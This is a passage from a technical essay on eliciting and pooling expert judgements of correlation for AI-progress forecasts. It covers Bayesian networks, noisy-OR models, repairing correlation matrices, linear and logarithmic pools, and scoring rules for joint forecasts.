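The missing arrow between c and a represents the assumption that the two are independent once investment is known. If investment has two states and each growth rate can be slow, medium or fast, this assumption reduces the number of probabilities to elicit from 17, for an unrestricted joint distribution, to nine. *Structured Expert Judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling of uncertainty* (Werner, 2018) reports that this kind of network is the dependence model most often combined with expert judgement.

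The tables grow quickly with the number of parents. A quantity with r states needs r - 1 probabilities for each combination of its parents' states, so if algorithmic progress had three states and four parents with three states each, its table would need 162 probabilities. Continuous networks avoid this by attaching a rank correlation to each arrow. The first arrow into a node has an ordinary rank correlation, and each further arrow has a conditional one, which measures the dependence that remains after accounting for the earlier parents.

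In 2005, Morales and colleagues built such a network with an airline pilot to predict how often aircraft abort landings at Schiphol airport. The pilot gave a 15% chance that aborted landings would be above their median if the distance between aircraft was above its median, which implies a rank correlation of -0.88. If the crosswind was also above its median, the pilot's answer rose to 18%, which implies a conditional rank correlation of 0.20. An unchanged 15% would have meant that crosswind had no further influence. The session took seven questions and two and a half hours, whereas a table for the same node would have needed over 1.2 million probabilities.

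The reduction is very large, but the questions are still about dependence, and the last one in that session had six conditions. The Delft exercise with air-pollution data, described earlier, tested answers to such questions. Morales-Nápoles and colleagues found that errors tended to grow with the number of conditions in all four cases, although the trend was statistically significant in only one.

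### Noisy-OR and other shortcuts

If the effect either happens or doesn't, the expert can judge each cause separately. The noisy-OR model assumes that each cause that is present has its own independent chance of producing the effect. If z₁, z₂ and so on are these chances for the causes that are present, and L is the "leak", the chance that something outside the model produces the effect, then

P(effect) = 1 - (1 - L) × (1 - z₁) × (1 - z₂) × …

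Suppose an investment collapse has a 60% chance of stalling algorithmic progress, limits on training have a 30% chance, and all other causes together have a 2% chance (the leak). If both the collapse and the limits occur, the chance of a stall is 1 - 0.98 × 0.4 × 0.7, or 73%. A full table for n causes needs 2ⁿ probabilities, while this method needs n + 1.

*Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (2013) reports that a table for three causes already contained eight directly assessed probabilities, and that replacing it with a noisy-OR gave almost identical results for most purposes. The noisy-OR's agreement with an expert's table doesn't show that either is accurate.

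In 2004, Adam Zagorecki and Marek Druzdzel tested accuracy by asking people about the causes of anti-gravity in an invented rock, which nobody could know in advance. According to Werner and colleagues, participants set the strength of three causes, watched whether the rock showed anti-gravity, and then gave the probabilities in three ways. Noisy-OR answers with a leak were closest to what participants had observed, and direct conditional probabilities were furthest from it. But the hidden relationship followed the noisy-OR rule, so the experiment could not show what happens when real causes interact.

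The best-performing question was how likely the effect is if one cause is present and all others are absent, "including those not modelled explicitly". That wording matters when the leak is large. With a leak of 30%, an answer of 60% means z is 0.60 if the expert excluded outside causes, but 0.43 if the expert included them.

An ordinary noisy-OR also can't represent a cause that makes the effect less likely, such as a chip shortage that pushes money into research. In *An Independence of Causal Interactions Model for Opposing Influences*, Maaskant and Druzdzel handle such causes by multiplying the noisy-OR probability by the chance that no opposing factor prevents the effect. If an emergency research programme had a 30% chance of preventing a stall, the 73% above would fall to 51%. They tested the method on 24 students, who each played a computer game with two promoting and two opposing inputs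 for up to 160 rounds. After they excluded one student who had apparently mixed up the two kinds of input, the average error was 0.238 with the method and 0.257 with full tables, a difference that was not statistically significant. The clearer benefit is that the method needs fewer questions, 21 instead of 1,024 for a node with ten parents.

Both experiments tested how well people report frequencies they have just observed. Neither compared a correlation derived from common causes with one the expert stated directly, which is the comparison that matters most here. Evidence from working networks is also limited, and *An Empirical Study of the Use of the Noisy-Or Model* notes that little was known about the shortcut's effect on a network's performance.

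Different shortcuts can also turn similar beliefs into very different probabilities. *Semi-Automatic Quantification of Bayesian Networks for Software Decision Support* (Perkusich, Nunes and colleagues, 2026) compared two shortcuts at a software research organisation. In the first, experts gave full distributions for a few combinations of causes, and weighted averages filled in the rest. The second placed ordered states such as "low" and "high" on a scale from 0 to 1 and combined them using weights and a chosen amount of spread. Both ranked the organisation's actual choices near the top.

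The probabilities behind those rankings differed much more. The median total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same event, was 0.30 for decisions about product features and 0.34 for decisions about interface designs. In one case it reached 0.89. A manager choosing between designs may need only the ranking, but an AI forecaster needs the probabilities, and a gap of 30 percentage points is larger than most of the effects of correlation in the running example.

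### Mapping scenarios before asking for numbers

Werner uses causes more modestly, to help experts think before they answer a question about dependence. For slow compute growth and slow algorithmic progress, the interview would go roughly like this:

1. The expert imagines that compute growth falls below a chosen percentile, such as the 5th, and lists possible reasons.
2. The interviewer and expert sort the reasons into trigger events, such as a financial crisis, and enabling conditions, such as lower spending on chips.
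3. The expert draws links from the triggers through the conditions to slow compute growth.
4. The expert copies the triggers to a blank map for algorithmic progress and works out what each would lead to there.
5. The expert gives the probability that algorithmic progress is also below its 5th percentile.
6. The experts see one another's maps anonymously and may revise their answers.

The process starts again for each percentile of interest. Unlike a Bayesian network, the map isn't part of the forecasting model, so nobody has to assign a number to every arrow.

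Werner tried this with five people who managed postgraduate courses at a British university, asking about the fee income of an established business course and a new data science course. Most thought that only events affecting the whole sector could push the first course's income below its 5th percentile, and that these would also reduce the second's. Their combined answers suited a copula with dependence in the lower tail and a rank correlation of 0.55. The maps also helped reveal a confusion between joint and conditional probabilities. One expert first judged the "perfect storm" of low income from both courses extremely unlikely, then realised that the question already assumed low income from the first.

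The experts said that the method gave them more confidence in their answers, but the study did not test whether the answers were accurate. Werner warns that a plausible causal story can make a scenario seem more likely than it is, and considers the method better suited to short time frames. This limitation matters more for AI forecasts that run for decades than for forecasts of compute growth from 2027 to 2030.

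### When the causes are not enough

Leaving out a cause can even change the sign of a correlation. In the earlier table, investment and the chip shock together give a correlation of 0.295. A modeller who asked only about the chip shock would get -0.08.

Dependence can also remain within each case. If r is the correlation between compute growth and algorithmic progress within a boom and within a slump, the investment example gives an overall correlation of

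ρ = 0.375 + 0.57r.

Researchers need compute for experiments in both booms and slumps, so r is probably not zero. If r is 0.3, the overall correlation is 0.55. If the expert says nothing about r, the overall correlation could be anywhere from -0.20 to 0.95, so the answers about investment rule out little besides a strong negative correlation.

One more question can detect both problems. The interviewer might say, "Suppose there is a boom, and compute grows by 0.9 OOM a year instead of the 0.75 you expected. Would you still expect 0.60 for algorithms?" If the expert would change the estimate, the diagram needs another cause or an arrow between the two rates. Werner describes the same rule for Bayesian networks, where a failure of conditional independence indicates a hidden variable. This question is directly about dependence, so common causes can make such questions easier, but the interviewer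 still has to ask at least one.

Some dependence does not come from a common cause. One example is the trade-off described earlier between estimates of past compute growth and past algorithmic progress. A list of future scenarios would not capture this dependence, but a network can represent it with arrows from both past rates to the measured total, which the analyst then fixes at its known value.

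The diagram may also describe the modeller's beliefs instead of the expert's. Suppose the modeller draws arrows from investment to both growth rates, but the expert thinks that better algorithms attract investment, which then buys chips. In both diagrams the two rates are independent once investment is known, so the expert's answers fit either one and give the same correlation. But if a credit crunch unrelated to AI cut investment, the modeller's diagram would imply slower algorithmic progress, while the expert wouldn't expect any slowdown.

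Experts who build the diagram themselves are more comfortable putting numbers on it, according to Werner. In a group, one dominant person can dictate the result, so it may be better to collect a diagram from each expert first.

### Building the cause into the model

A modeller could instead add investment to the forecasting model's equations, so that each simulation draws a boom or a slump and then calculates both growth rates. The modeller then doesn't have to choose a correlation of 0.375, but the model has three new parameters: the chance of a boom, its effect on compute and its effect on algorithms. A more realistic model would also need the length of the boom and the delay between investment and new chips.

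The new parameters can also depend on one another. An expert who is unsure how strongly money affects progress might expect that if its effect on compute is large, its effect on algorithms is large too. Suppose each effect has a standard deviation of 0.1 OOM a year, and the total standard deviations and the midpoints between boom and slump stay the same. As the correlation between the two effects rises from -0.8 to 0.8, the correlation between the growth rates rises only from 0.325 to 0.425. In this example, asking about the common cause works better than asking about the correlation directly, because the forecast hardly depends on the correlation that is still unknown.

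Modelling a common cause doesn't always remove the need to choose correlations. Davidson built investment into the takeoff model's equations, but still had to choose the correlations between different kinds of investment, which, as discussed earlier, were influential.

A modeller who adds the cause must also remove its effect from any correlation already in the model. Suppose the expert's original correlation of 0.375 came entirely from investment. If the modeller adds investment booms and slumps but still draws the remaining variation in the two rates with a correlation of 0.375, the model counts investment twice and the overall correlation rises to 0.59.

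## How are many pairwise judgements and several experts combined?

Analysts usually collect pairwise judgements in a correlation matrix, a table with one row and one column for each parameter, and combine several experts' judgements by averaging their probability distributions. Both steps can distort the experts' beliefs. Correlations stated one pair at a time may contradict each other, and the averaged distribution can make parameters dependent in a way that no expert believes.

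The number of pairs also grows quickly, since a model with n parameters has n(n - 1)/2 of them. Ten parameters make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. METR counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model, which would make 528 pairs and take almost nine hours to judge at one minute each.

### How correlations contradict each other

Suppose an expert gives investment growth a correlation of 0.8 with compute growth and 0.8 with algorithmic progress. These two answers restrict the third correlation, between compute growth and algorithmic progress. To see why, measure each quantity in standard deviations from its mean, and call compute growth A, investment growth B and algorithmic progress C. Then

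A = 0.8B + 0.6U and C = 0.8B + 0.6V,

where U and V are the parts of A and C that are uncorrelated with B, scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The 0.6 is √(1 - 0.8²), which gives A and C a variance of 1. Multiplying the two expressions and taking the mean gives

correlation of A and C = 0.64 + 0.36 × (correlation of U and V).

The correlation of U and V lies between -1 and 1, so the correlation of A and C must be at least 0.28. In general, it lies within √((1 - r²)(1 - s²)) of rs, where r and s are the other two correlations. The same limit applies to rank correlations because they are ordinary correlations between percentiles. A normal copula raises the minimum rank correlation from 0.28 to 0.31.

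An expert who answers 0.8, 0.8 and 0 has therefore described an impossible joint distribution. The variance of A + C - 1.6B would be -0.56, and a variance can't be negative. A correlation matrix is valid only if no weighted sum of the parameters has a negative variance, a condition called positive semidefiniteness.

Few tables of numbers meet this condition. Under a formula used in *Correlation Matrices in High Dimensions* (Hansen, 2026), random entries between -1 and 1 make a valid matrix 62% of the time for three parameters and 2% of the time for five. For ten parameters, the chance is about 2 in 10¹⁴. Experts don't answer at random, and coherent beliefs always produce a valid matrix, but small errors in stating them can make the matrix invalid. If an expert believes that all 45 correlations among ten parameters are 0.5, and states each with an independent error of about 0.2, the resulting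 matrix will almost always be invalid. Weak correlations are safer, and with ten parameters, any set of correlations between -0.11 and 0.11 is valid.

Editing a valid matrix can also make it invalid. *Projection methods in conic optimization* (2011) describes this problem in finance, where analysts change a few correlations by hand to see how a portfolio would be affected. A forecaster who changed one cell of a matrix like Davidson's could have the same problem.

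### Repairing the matrix

The table shows what five remedies do to the answers 0.8, 0.8 and 0. The last column applies them to the running example.

| Remedy | Investment and compute | Investment and algorithms | Compute and algorithms | Arrival within 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest valid matrix | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 8% |
| Nearest valid matrix with a safety margin | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 9% |
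| Shrink all correlations equally | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 8% |
| Keep the first two answers and move the third as little as possible | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 11% |
| Keep the first two answers and assume no other link | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 13% |

The nearest valid matrix is the one with the smallest total squared change. Software finds it easily, even for thousands of parameters, but it spreads the change over all the answers, so the expert's zero has become 0.05. *An Overview on the Estimation of Large Covariance and Precision Matrices* (2015) points out that, in general, the nearest valid matrix need not keep zeros. Even if an expert is certain that two parameters are unrelated, a mistake about a third can make them correlated in the corrected matrix.

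The repaired matrix is also only just valid, because some weighted sum has a variance of exactly zero. Here, anyone who learned compute growth and algorithmic progress would know investment growth exactly, and the expert said nothing close to that. The safety margin in the second row avoids this by requiring every weighted sum whose squared weights add up to 1 to have a variance of at least 0.1. Hansen shows that the analyst can apply this margin with existing software. The analyst divides the correlations by 0.9, finds the nearest valid matrix, and multiplies its correlations by 0.9.

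Shrinking every correlation by the same factor preserves zeros and the ratios between answers, but in a larger matrix it also weakens correlations that did not contribute to the contradiction.

There is a good argument for automatic repair when the errors are random. Hansen proves that if independent errors with a mean of zero disturb a valid matrix, replacing the disturbed matrix with the nearest valid one removes a share of the squared error that approaches 100% as the number of parameters grows. But ten parameters are few, and an expert's errors are unlikely to be independent. Someone who overestimates the effect of investment on one parameter will probably overestimate it on others.

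An interviewer can prevent contradictions by calculating the permitted range before each question. After two answers of 0.8, the expert would see that the third must lie between 0.28 and 1. The drawback is that the order of the questions then affects which answers are allowed. If the expert had first said 0 for compute and algorithms, and then 0.8 for investment and compute, the correlation of investment and algorithms could not have exceeded 0.6.

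For a contradiction this large, I would be wrong to choose for the expert, and so would any algorithm.

 The remedies put the chance of early arrival anywhere from 8% to 13%, and only the expert can say which answer was the mistake.

### Asking questions that cannot clash

A vine avoids contradictions by replacing some correlations with conditional ones. For three parameters, the expert gives the correlations of investment with compute and with algorithms, and the correlation that would remain between compute and algorithms if investment were known. That last number is the correlation of U and V in the derivation above, so it can be anything from -1 to 1. If it is zero, compute and algorithms have a correlation of 0.64, as in the last row of the table.

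With a vine, the analyst can use every answer exactly as the expert gave it, but the questions get harder as conditions are added. Ten parameters need nine ordinary correlations, eight that are conditional on one other parameter, seven conditional on two, and so on up to one conditional on eight, which is still 45 questions. The analyst can stop after the correlations with one condition and assume that the rest are zero, which leaves 17 questions. The expert should then check the ordinary correlations that this implies for the other pairs, since nobody asked about them.

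Bayesian networks with rank correlations on their arrows have the same guarantee. In *Structured Expert Elicitation of Dependence Between River Tributaries Using Nonparametric Bayesian Networks*, Rongen, Morales-Nápoles and colleagues (2025) asked seven experts how peak flows in ten tributaries of the river Meuse depend on each other. Each expert drew a network in a program that displayed the resulting matrix, and all finished within half an hour. Every matrix came closer to the observed correlations than 95% of randomly generated networks. Two experts linked the tributaries through shared rainfall, but their matrices did not look distinctly different from the others. These results are encouraging, but ten rivers in one catchment are an easier case than ten parameters of an AI forecast, because the experts judged a single kind of quantity and could start from a map.

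A factor model extends the previous section's common causes to many parameters. With one factor, each parameter has a loading between -1 and 1, and the correlation of any two parameters is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8 for compute growth, 0.6 for algorithmic progress and -0.5 for deployment lag give correlations of 0.48, -0.40 and -0.30. Ten parameters need only ten numbers, and the correlation matrix is always valid. But a single factor cannot represent an extra link between just two parameters. An expert who thinks that chips also speed up algorithmic progress by allowing more experiments, regardless of investment, would have to add a second factor or accept a correlation that is too low.

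The approach that takes the least effort is to ask only about pairs that matter to the forecast. In the variance formula from the first section, a pair's importance is the product of the two parameters' sensitivities and standard deviations. Suppose three parameters would each give the arrival date a standard deviation of 1 year on their own, and seven others 0.1 year each. If all are independent, the date has a standard deviation of 1.8 years. Correlations of 0.5 among the three important parameters raise it to 2.5 years, and correlations of 0.5 among all ten raise it to 2.9. The three pairs of important parameters therefore account for most of the increase, but the other 42 pairs can still add up if they all change the variance in the same direction.

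The analyst also has to fill in the correlations the expert wasn't asked about, and zero may be inconsistent with the expert's other answers. If the expert gave investment a correlation of 0.8 with both compute and algorithms, the neutral value for the correlation between compute and algorithms is 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8), which assumes the two are linked only through investment.

### How pooling creates dependence

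Two experts might each believe that compute growth and algorithmic progress are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.2 OOM a year for each. The first expects 0.8 OOM a year for compute and 0.7 for algorithms, and the second expects 0.4 and 0.3. The most common way to combine their beliefs is a linear pool, a weighted average of their probabilities. A simulation can produce it by picking an expert at random and drawing both rates from that expert's joint distribution.

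The covariance in the pool has two parts:

Cov(c, a) = average of the experts' own covariances + covariance of their means.

The first part is zero. With equal weights, each expert's means lie 0.2 above or 0.2 below the average for both rates, so the second part is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Each rate has a variance of 0.04 within experts and 0.04 between them, or 0.08 in total, so the correlation is 0.04/0.08 = 0.5.

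This correlation makes sense for someone who doesn't know which expert to believe. If compute growth turns out to be 0.8, exactly what the first expert predicted, Bayes' theorem raises that expert's weight from 50% to 88%. The pool's estimate of algorithmic progress then rises from 0.5 to 0.65, even though neither expert would have changed their own estimate. If one expert had instead expected 0.8 for compute growth and 0.3 for algorithmic progress, and the other 0.4 and 0.7, the correlation would have been -0.5. Experts could disagree in this way if they agreed about total past progress but attributed different shares of it to compute and algorithms.

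Averaging each parameter separately loses this information:

| Method | Standard deviation of each rate | Correlation | Arrival within 4 years | More than 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average each percentile, then assume independence | 0.20 | 0 | 8% | 4% |
| Average each rate's probabilities, then assume independence | 0.28 | 0 | 16% | 11% |
| Average the joint distributions | 0.28 | 0.5 | 25% | 18% |

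Averaging percentiles combines the experts' medians for compute, then their 90th percentiles for compute, and so on. This discards the information that the same expert gave the high numbers for both compute and algorithms. It also makes the combined range only as wide as the average of the experts' ranges, however much they disagree. Averaging the experts' probabilities separately for each parameter widens the range when they disagree, but still discards the link between each expert's answers on compute and algorithms.

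*Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) raises a related objection to linear pools with fixed weights. In its example, someone consults two professors and includes a question about whether Nixon was an extraterrestrial, to find out whose opinions to take seriously. Because the weights are fixed, the answers don't change how much each professor's other opinions count. An expert's joint beliefs can likewise contain evidence of reliability that the separate marginals lack.

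### Correlation across survey respondents

An analyst might calculate the correlation between survey respondents' estimates of two parameters. The two experts above each believe the parameters have a correlation of 0, but the correlation between their estimates would be 1, because the expert with the higher estimate of compute growth also has the higher estimate of algorithmic progress.

The two numbers can even have opposite signs. If both experts believed in a correlation of -0.5, the covariance within each would be -0.02. The difference between their means would still add 0.04, so the pool would have a correlation of 0.25. Conversely, if everyone gives the same medians, there is no correlation across respondents, even if each of them believes in a correlation of 0.7.

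Correlation across respondents shows how their disagreements on one question relate to their disagreements on another. Some people may be more optimistic about technology in general, or define a milestone more loosely, which affects all their answers. This correlation belongs in a forecast that treats the panel as a set of rival views, but it can't replace asking what each respondent believes. Organisers who want to build a joint pool later need to keep each person's answers together, because published medians are not enough.

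### More experts or more methods?

An analyst with a limited budget could ask one expert about a correlation in several ways or ask several experts once each. Winkler and Clemen (2004) compared these options in *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*. Adding experts and adding methods both improved the accuracy of correlation judgements, with diminishing returns, but adding experts generally helped much more. Adding either also made accuracy much less variable, which reduces the risk of a very bad estimate. Averaging only the judgements of experts who did particularly well individually improved accuracy the most.

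The advantage of more people is easy to explain if one person's answers share the same misconceptions. For the average of k judgements, the earlier formula for three correlated estimates becomes

√(q + (1 - q)/k)

times the error of a single judgement, where q is the correlation between their errors. With q at 0.3 between people and 0.8 between one person's methods (numbers chosen for illustration), four people reduce the error by 31% and four methods by only 8%. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* likewise notes that the benefit of more advisers depends on the correlation between them. AI forecasters tend to read the same trend data and the same few models, so a tenth forecaster may add very little.

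### Weighting experts by performance

Winkler and Clemen's result suggests giving better experts more weight. For single quantities, the usual method scores experts on seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) randomly scrambled the expert panels of 49 studies to test whether differences in performance were due to luck, and found that luck could not explain them. Medians from performance-weighted combinations improved on the average of the experts' medians by 58%. Performance weighting is still debated, and according to Hanea (2018), opponents argue that stable differences between experts are too difficult to measure.

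There is much less evidence on combining judgements of dependence. Werner and colleagues report a study in which eight experts judged how the amount of rain depends on its duration in two Dutch towns. Equal weights gave rank correlations of 0.26 to 0.33. Performance weights gave 0.58 to 0.61, much closer to the measured value of about 0.62, but their scores match those of the single best expert in every case. The method apparently picked whoever was closest to the measured value, and was then judged on the same data. The best expert also differed between the most extreme 5% of values and values above the median.

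In the Meuse study, performance weights did about as well as equal weights. On a scale from 0 to 1 for closeness to the observed matrix, equal weights scored 0.439, performance weights 0.437 and the best expert 0.444. A combination of the two best experts scored 0.468, but again it could be chosen only with hindsight. When Rongen and colleagues added an imaginary bad expert, performance weights did better than equal weights.

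They also searched for the weights that would have given the best possible score, and these gave a very large weight to the expert with the worst matrix. That expert's correlations were too high, which compensated for the others' being too low. For example, if the true correlation is 0.5 and three experts say 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, their average is 0.53, but it falls to 0.35 without the least accurate expert.

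Weighting experts by their performance on single quantities is a poor substitute for testing how well they judge dependence. In the Delft exercise by Morales-Nápoles and colleagues, this method would have given all the weight in one group to the participant mentioned earlier who was among the worst at judging dependence, and 93% of the weight in the other group to someone who was not among the best. In the Meuse study, the expert who did worst on single quantities came second on dependence, and the rank correlation between the two skills was 0.21. That study's seven experts are too few to rule out a strong relation, but an AI forecaster's record on separate questions does not justify giving a large weight to their judgements of correlation.

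Analysts did not describe how they combined experts' judgements in about 37% of the case studies that Werner and colleagues reviewed. They used performance weights in about 22% and equal weights in about 19%.

### Should a pool keep independence that everyone accepts?

Linear pools, which average experts' probabilities, can make two parameters dependent even when every expert considers them independent, although it seems natural for a combined forecast to preserve that agreement. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (Pennock and Wellman, 2013) gives an example in which one person assigns each of two events a 50% chance, another assigns them 80% and 60%, and both consider the events independent. The averages are 65% and 55%, so independence would require a 35.75% chance of both events, but averaging the two people's joint probabilities gives 36.5%.

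A logarithmic pool raises each expert's probability to the power of that expert's weight, multiplies the results together, and rescales them to add up to 1. When two events are considered alone, it always preserves independence between them. In the running example, it gives independent rates with means of 0.6 and 0.5 and standard deviations of 0.2. Averaging percentiles gives the same result, in which the experts' disagreement adds nothing to the uncertainty.

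When a third event is included, even the logarithmic pool can create dependence between two events that the experts consider independent. Suppose two experts agree that fast compute growth and fast algorithmic progress each have a 50% chance and are independent. They also agree on the probability of a certain milestone unless both rates are fast, in which case one expert gives 90% and the other 10%. Pooling all three events together lowers the chance that both rates are fast from 25%, which both experts gave, to 17%, because logarithmic pooling takes probability away from combinations whose consequences the experts dispute.

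Pennock and Wellman cite a 1987 proof by Genest and Wagner that, for any problem with at least five possible outcomes, no method of pooling experts' probabilities can preserve every independence the experts share. The proof assumes that no single expert dictates the result, and that the relative probability of two outcomes in the pool depends only on what the experts think of those two outcomes. It applies even to two growth rates that can each be slow, medium or fast, because together they have nine possible outcomes.

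Other reasonable requirements also conflict. With a linear pool, the result depends on whether the experts' beliefs are combined before or after they are updated on new data. In the example with two growth rates, combining first gave 0.65 for algorithmic progress, while updating first and keeping equal weights would leave it at 0.5. Logarithmic pools avoid this, but as the milestone example shows, they can change a probability that everyone agrees on. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports a reply from Dennis Lindley and others, who argued that a pool is not any one person's belief, so it need not behave like one.

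The case for preserving independence is strongest when the experts have a structural reason to think two parameters are independent, such as the absence of any causal path between them. Werner and colleagues accept linear pools partly because they think experts should give such reasons separately. But even a sound structural reason doesn't settle what the user of a forecast should believe. Both experts may be right that compute growth doesn't affect algorithmic progress, and the user may still learn from compute growth which expert understands AI better.

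The user should draw that inference only if being right about compute makes an expert more credible about algorithms. No pooling formula addresses this question. If the expert does become more credible, averaging the joint distributions is reasonable and gives a 25% chance of arrival within four years. If not, the user can average each rate's probabilities separately, which gives 16%.

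## How could elicited dependence be checked against events?

Checking elicited dependence against events takes many forecasts, because a single pair of outcomes is compatible with almost any correlation and so provides little evidence about it. Suppose compute growth and algorithmic progress both turn out one standard deviation above the expert's means. That result is 1.8 times as likely under a correlation of 0.6 as under independence, so someone who found the two equally plausible should now give 0.6 a probability of 65%. If compute growth had instead been one standard deviation above its mean and algorithmic progress one standard deviation below, the result would have been 3.6 times as likely under independence.

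If the true correlation is 0.6, each independent pair typically multiplies the odds favouring 0.6 over independence by 1.25, so it takes about 13 pairs to reach odds of 20 to 1. Estimating the correlation precisely takes many more. The usual method converts the sample correlation r to ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 - r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n - 3) for n pairs. With 30 pairs and a sample correlation of 0.5, the converted value is 0.55 ± 0.38, which corresponds to a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.73 for the correlation. With about 220 pairs and the same sample correlation, the interval would be 0.39 to 0.59.

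The running example concerns average growth over three years, so 30 separate periods would take 90 years. Shorter periods supply more pairs of outcomes, but an investment boom can last several years, so successive pairs are not independent. The correlation in a forecaster's uncertainty about the long-run averages may also differ from the correlation between yearly fluctuations.

### Test questions and the dependence calibration score

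An analyst can test experts now with seed questions about known correlations. To mark the answers, Oswaldo Morales-Nápoles and Daniël Worm proposed the dependence calibration score in 2013. It is one minus the Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Under a normal copula the distance depends only on the true correlation matrix R and the expert's matrix S:

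H = √(1 - |R|^(1/4) × |S|^(1/4) / |½R + ½S|^(1/2)).

The vertical bars stand for the determinant, which for two parameters is 1 - ρ². Suppose the true correlation is 0.6 and an expert states independence. The determinants are then 0.64 and 1, and the averaged matrix has a correlation of 0.3 and a determinant of 0.91. The fraction is 0.894/0.954, or 0.938, and the distance is √0.062, or 0.25. The score is 0.75, which is fairly high for an expert who missed the dependence entirely.

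The formula in the review by Werner and colleagues has a misprint that averages the two determinants instead of taking the determinant of the averaged matrix. The table shows both versions when the true correlation is 0.6.

| Correlation the expert states | Correct score | Score with the misprint |
|---|---|---|
| -0.6 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
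| 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

With the misprinted formula, an expert who states a correlation of -0.6 when the true value is 0.6 gets a perfect score, because the two correlation matrices have the same determinant. Morales-Nápoles and colleagues had already rejected the determinant as a test of experts because infinitely many matrices can have the same determinant. Rongen and colleagues use the correct formula and prove that as the score approaches 1, every stated correlation must approach the true one.

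Even the correct score can penalize a smaller error more than a larger one. If the true correlation is 0.6, stating 0.9 scores lower than stating independence, although 0.9 is closer, because a correlation near 1 nearly rules out outcomes that would occur often. The score also falls as parameters are added. An expert who calls all parameters independent when every pair has a correlation of 0.6 scores 0.75 with two parameters but 0.34 with nine. Scores are therefore comparable only between experts who answered the same questions.

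In the Meuse study, where the best of seven experts scored 0.444 on nine tributaries, Rongen and colleagues also used log-likelihood to measure how probable each expert's matrix made the 106 observed high-water events. Higher is better, and the best expert scored -934 and the worst -2,443. Treating all nine tributaries as independent would have scored about -1,350, and two experts did worse. Both had passed the study's significance test on the dependence calibration score, so an analyst who relies on that score alone could approve a matrix that predicts events worse than assuming independence does.

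The "known" answer may be an estimate from limited data. Morales-Nápoles and colleagues therefore suggest drawing repeated samples from the true distribution and checking whether the expert's matrix is further from the true matrix than the samples' matrices are. The best matrix in their Delft exercise scored 0.87 and was indistinguishable from the true matrix with samples of up to 300.

For AI, the test questions could use the unpublished statistics suggested earlier, such as how benchmark scores vary with training compute across a developer's models. As with the laboratory experiments, a good result would be weaker evidence about judgments of a single future.

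### Repeated short-term forecasts

A forecaster could predict the same two quantities every quarter, state their correlation each time, and compare it with the correlation between the forecast errors. The comparison uses errors because the forecaster may have foreseen much of the movement in the quantities themselves. Two quantities that both grow steadily are highly correlated over time, even if their forecast errors are unrelated.

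The marginals need checking too. Dividing each error by the stated standard deviation, or converting each outcome to its percentile in the forecast, puts different quarters on the same scale. If the forecasts for both quantities are consistently too low, nearly all the outcomes will lie above both medians, even if the errors are uncorrelated around their averages. An analyst who counts how often the two outcomes fall on the same side of their medians will then wrongly infer strong dependence.

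A stated correlation can be checked once the first outcome is known. An expert who gives the two growth rates in the running example a correlation of 0.6 should raise the estimate for algorithmic progress by 0.12 OOM a year on learning that compute growth was one standard deviation above the expert's estimate. If the expert leaves the estimate for algorithmic progress unchanged, either other news has offset the change or the stated correlation did not describe how the expert thinks. This tests whether the expert acts on the stated correlation, which could still be wrong.

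### Scores for joint forecasts

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, and in the versions below, lower is better. The rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if any other report has a worse expected score. Scoring each quantity separately cannot test the forecast dependence between them.

The logarithmic score is the most direct. If the forecast gives the joint outcome y a density f(y), the score is

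-ln f(y).

The log score is strictly proper, so with enough outcomes it can detect any error in the joint distribution. If two quantities are jointly normal with a true correlation ρ, a forecast that has the right marginals but assumes independence scores worse by an average of -½ ln(1 - ρ²). When ρ is 0.6, the difference is 0.22 per pair, which is where the factor of 1.25 above comes from. However, computing the log score requires a density, and a simulation produces only draws.

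Instead of specifying a joint density, forecasters can give probabilities for the four combinations of above and below each median. This is easier for experts, but it discards information about how far the outcomes fell from the medians, so testing the forecast takes more data. At a correlation of 0.6, it takes about 35 pairs of outcomes instead of 13 to reach the same odds against independence.

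The energy score works directly with simulated draws:

E‖X - y‖ - ½ E‖X - X′‖.

Here X and X′ are independent draws from the joint forecast, and the bars denote straight-line distance. The first term penalises forecasts far from the outcome, and the second stops forecasters from gaining by making the forecast too narrow. The score is strictly proper, but *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) reports evidence from several studies that the score responds too strongly to the marginals.

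The variogram score looks at differences between quantities. For the two growth rates it is, up to a constant factor,

(|c - a|^p - E|C - A|^p)²,

where C and A are the forecast values, c and a the outcomes, and p is usually 0.5 or 1. If the forecast correlation is too low, the simulated gaps between the rates are too large, and the score gets worse on average. But a forecast that is too slow by the same amount on both rates gets exactly the same score as a correct one. The score also can't distinguish standard deviations of 0.2 with a correlation of 0.6 from standard deviations of 0.126 with no correlation, since both give c - a the same distribution. It is proper but not strictly proper, so it needs a separate check of the marginals.

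Researchers disagree about whether the energy score or the variogram score is better at detecting wrong correlations. In *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, Ziel and Berk (2019) simulated 512 forecasts of two normal quantities with a true correlation of -0.8. Forecasting a correlation of 0.3 instead worsened the energy score by 5% and the variogram score by about 25%. They argue that such percentages are misleading because a change in a score should be judged against the score's random variation. In tests that did this, the energy score did slightly better overall. When the true correlation was zero, tests using the energy score clearly rejected forecasts of 0.4 or more, while those using the variogram score clearly rejected only forecasts of 0.6 or more.

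*Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) found the opposite with financial data. The energy score was generally worse at distinguishing between models, and the variogram score with p = 0.5 gave the fewest errors. *Bivariate Postprocessing of Wind Vectors* (2026) also describes the variogram score as more sensitive to wrong correlations. The ranking probably depends on the data and the number of quantities involved.

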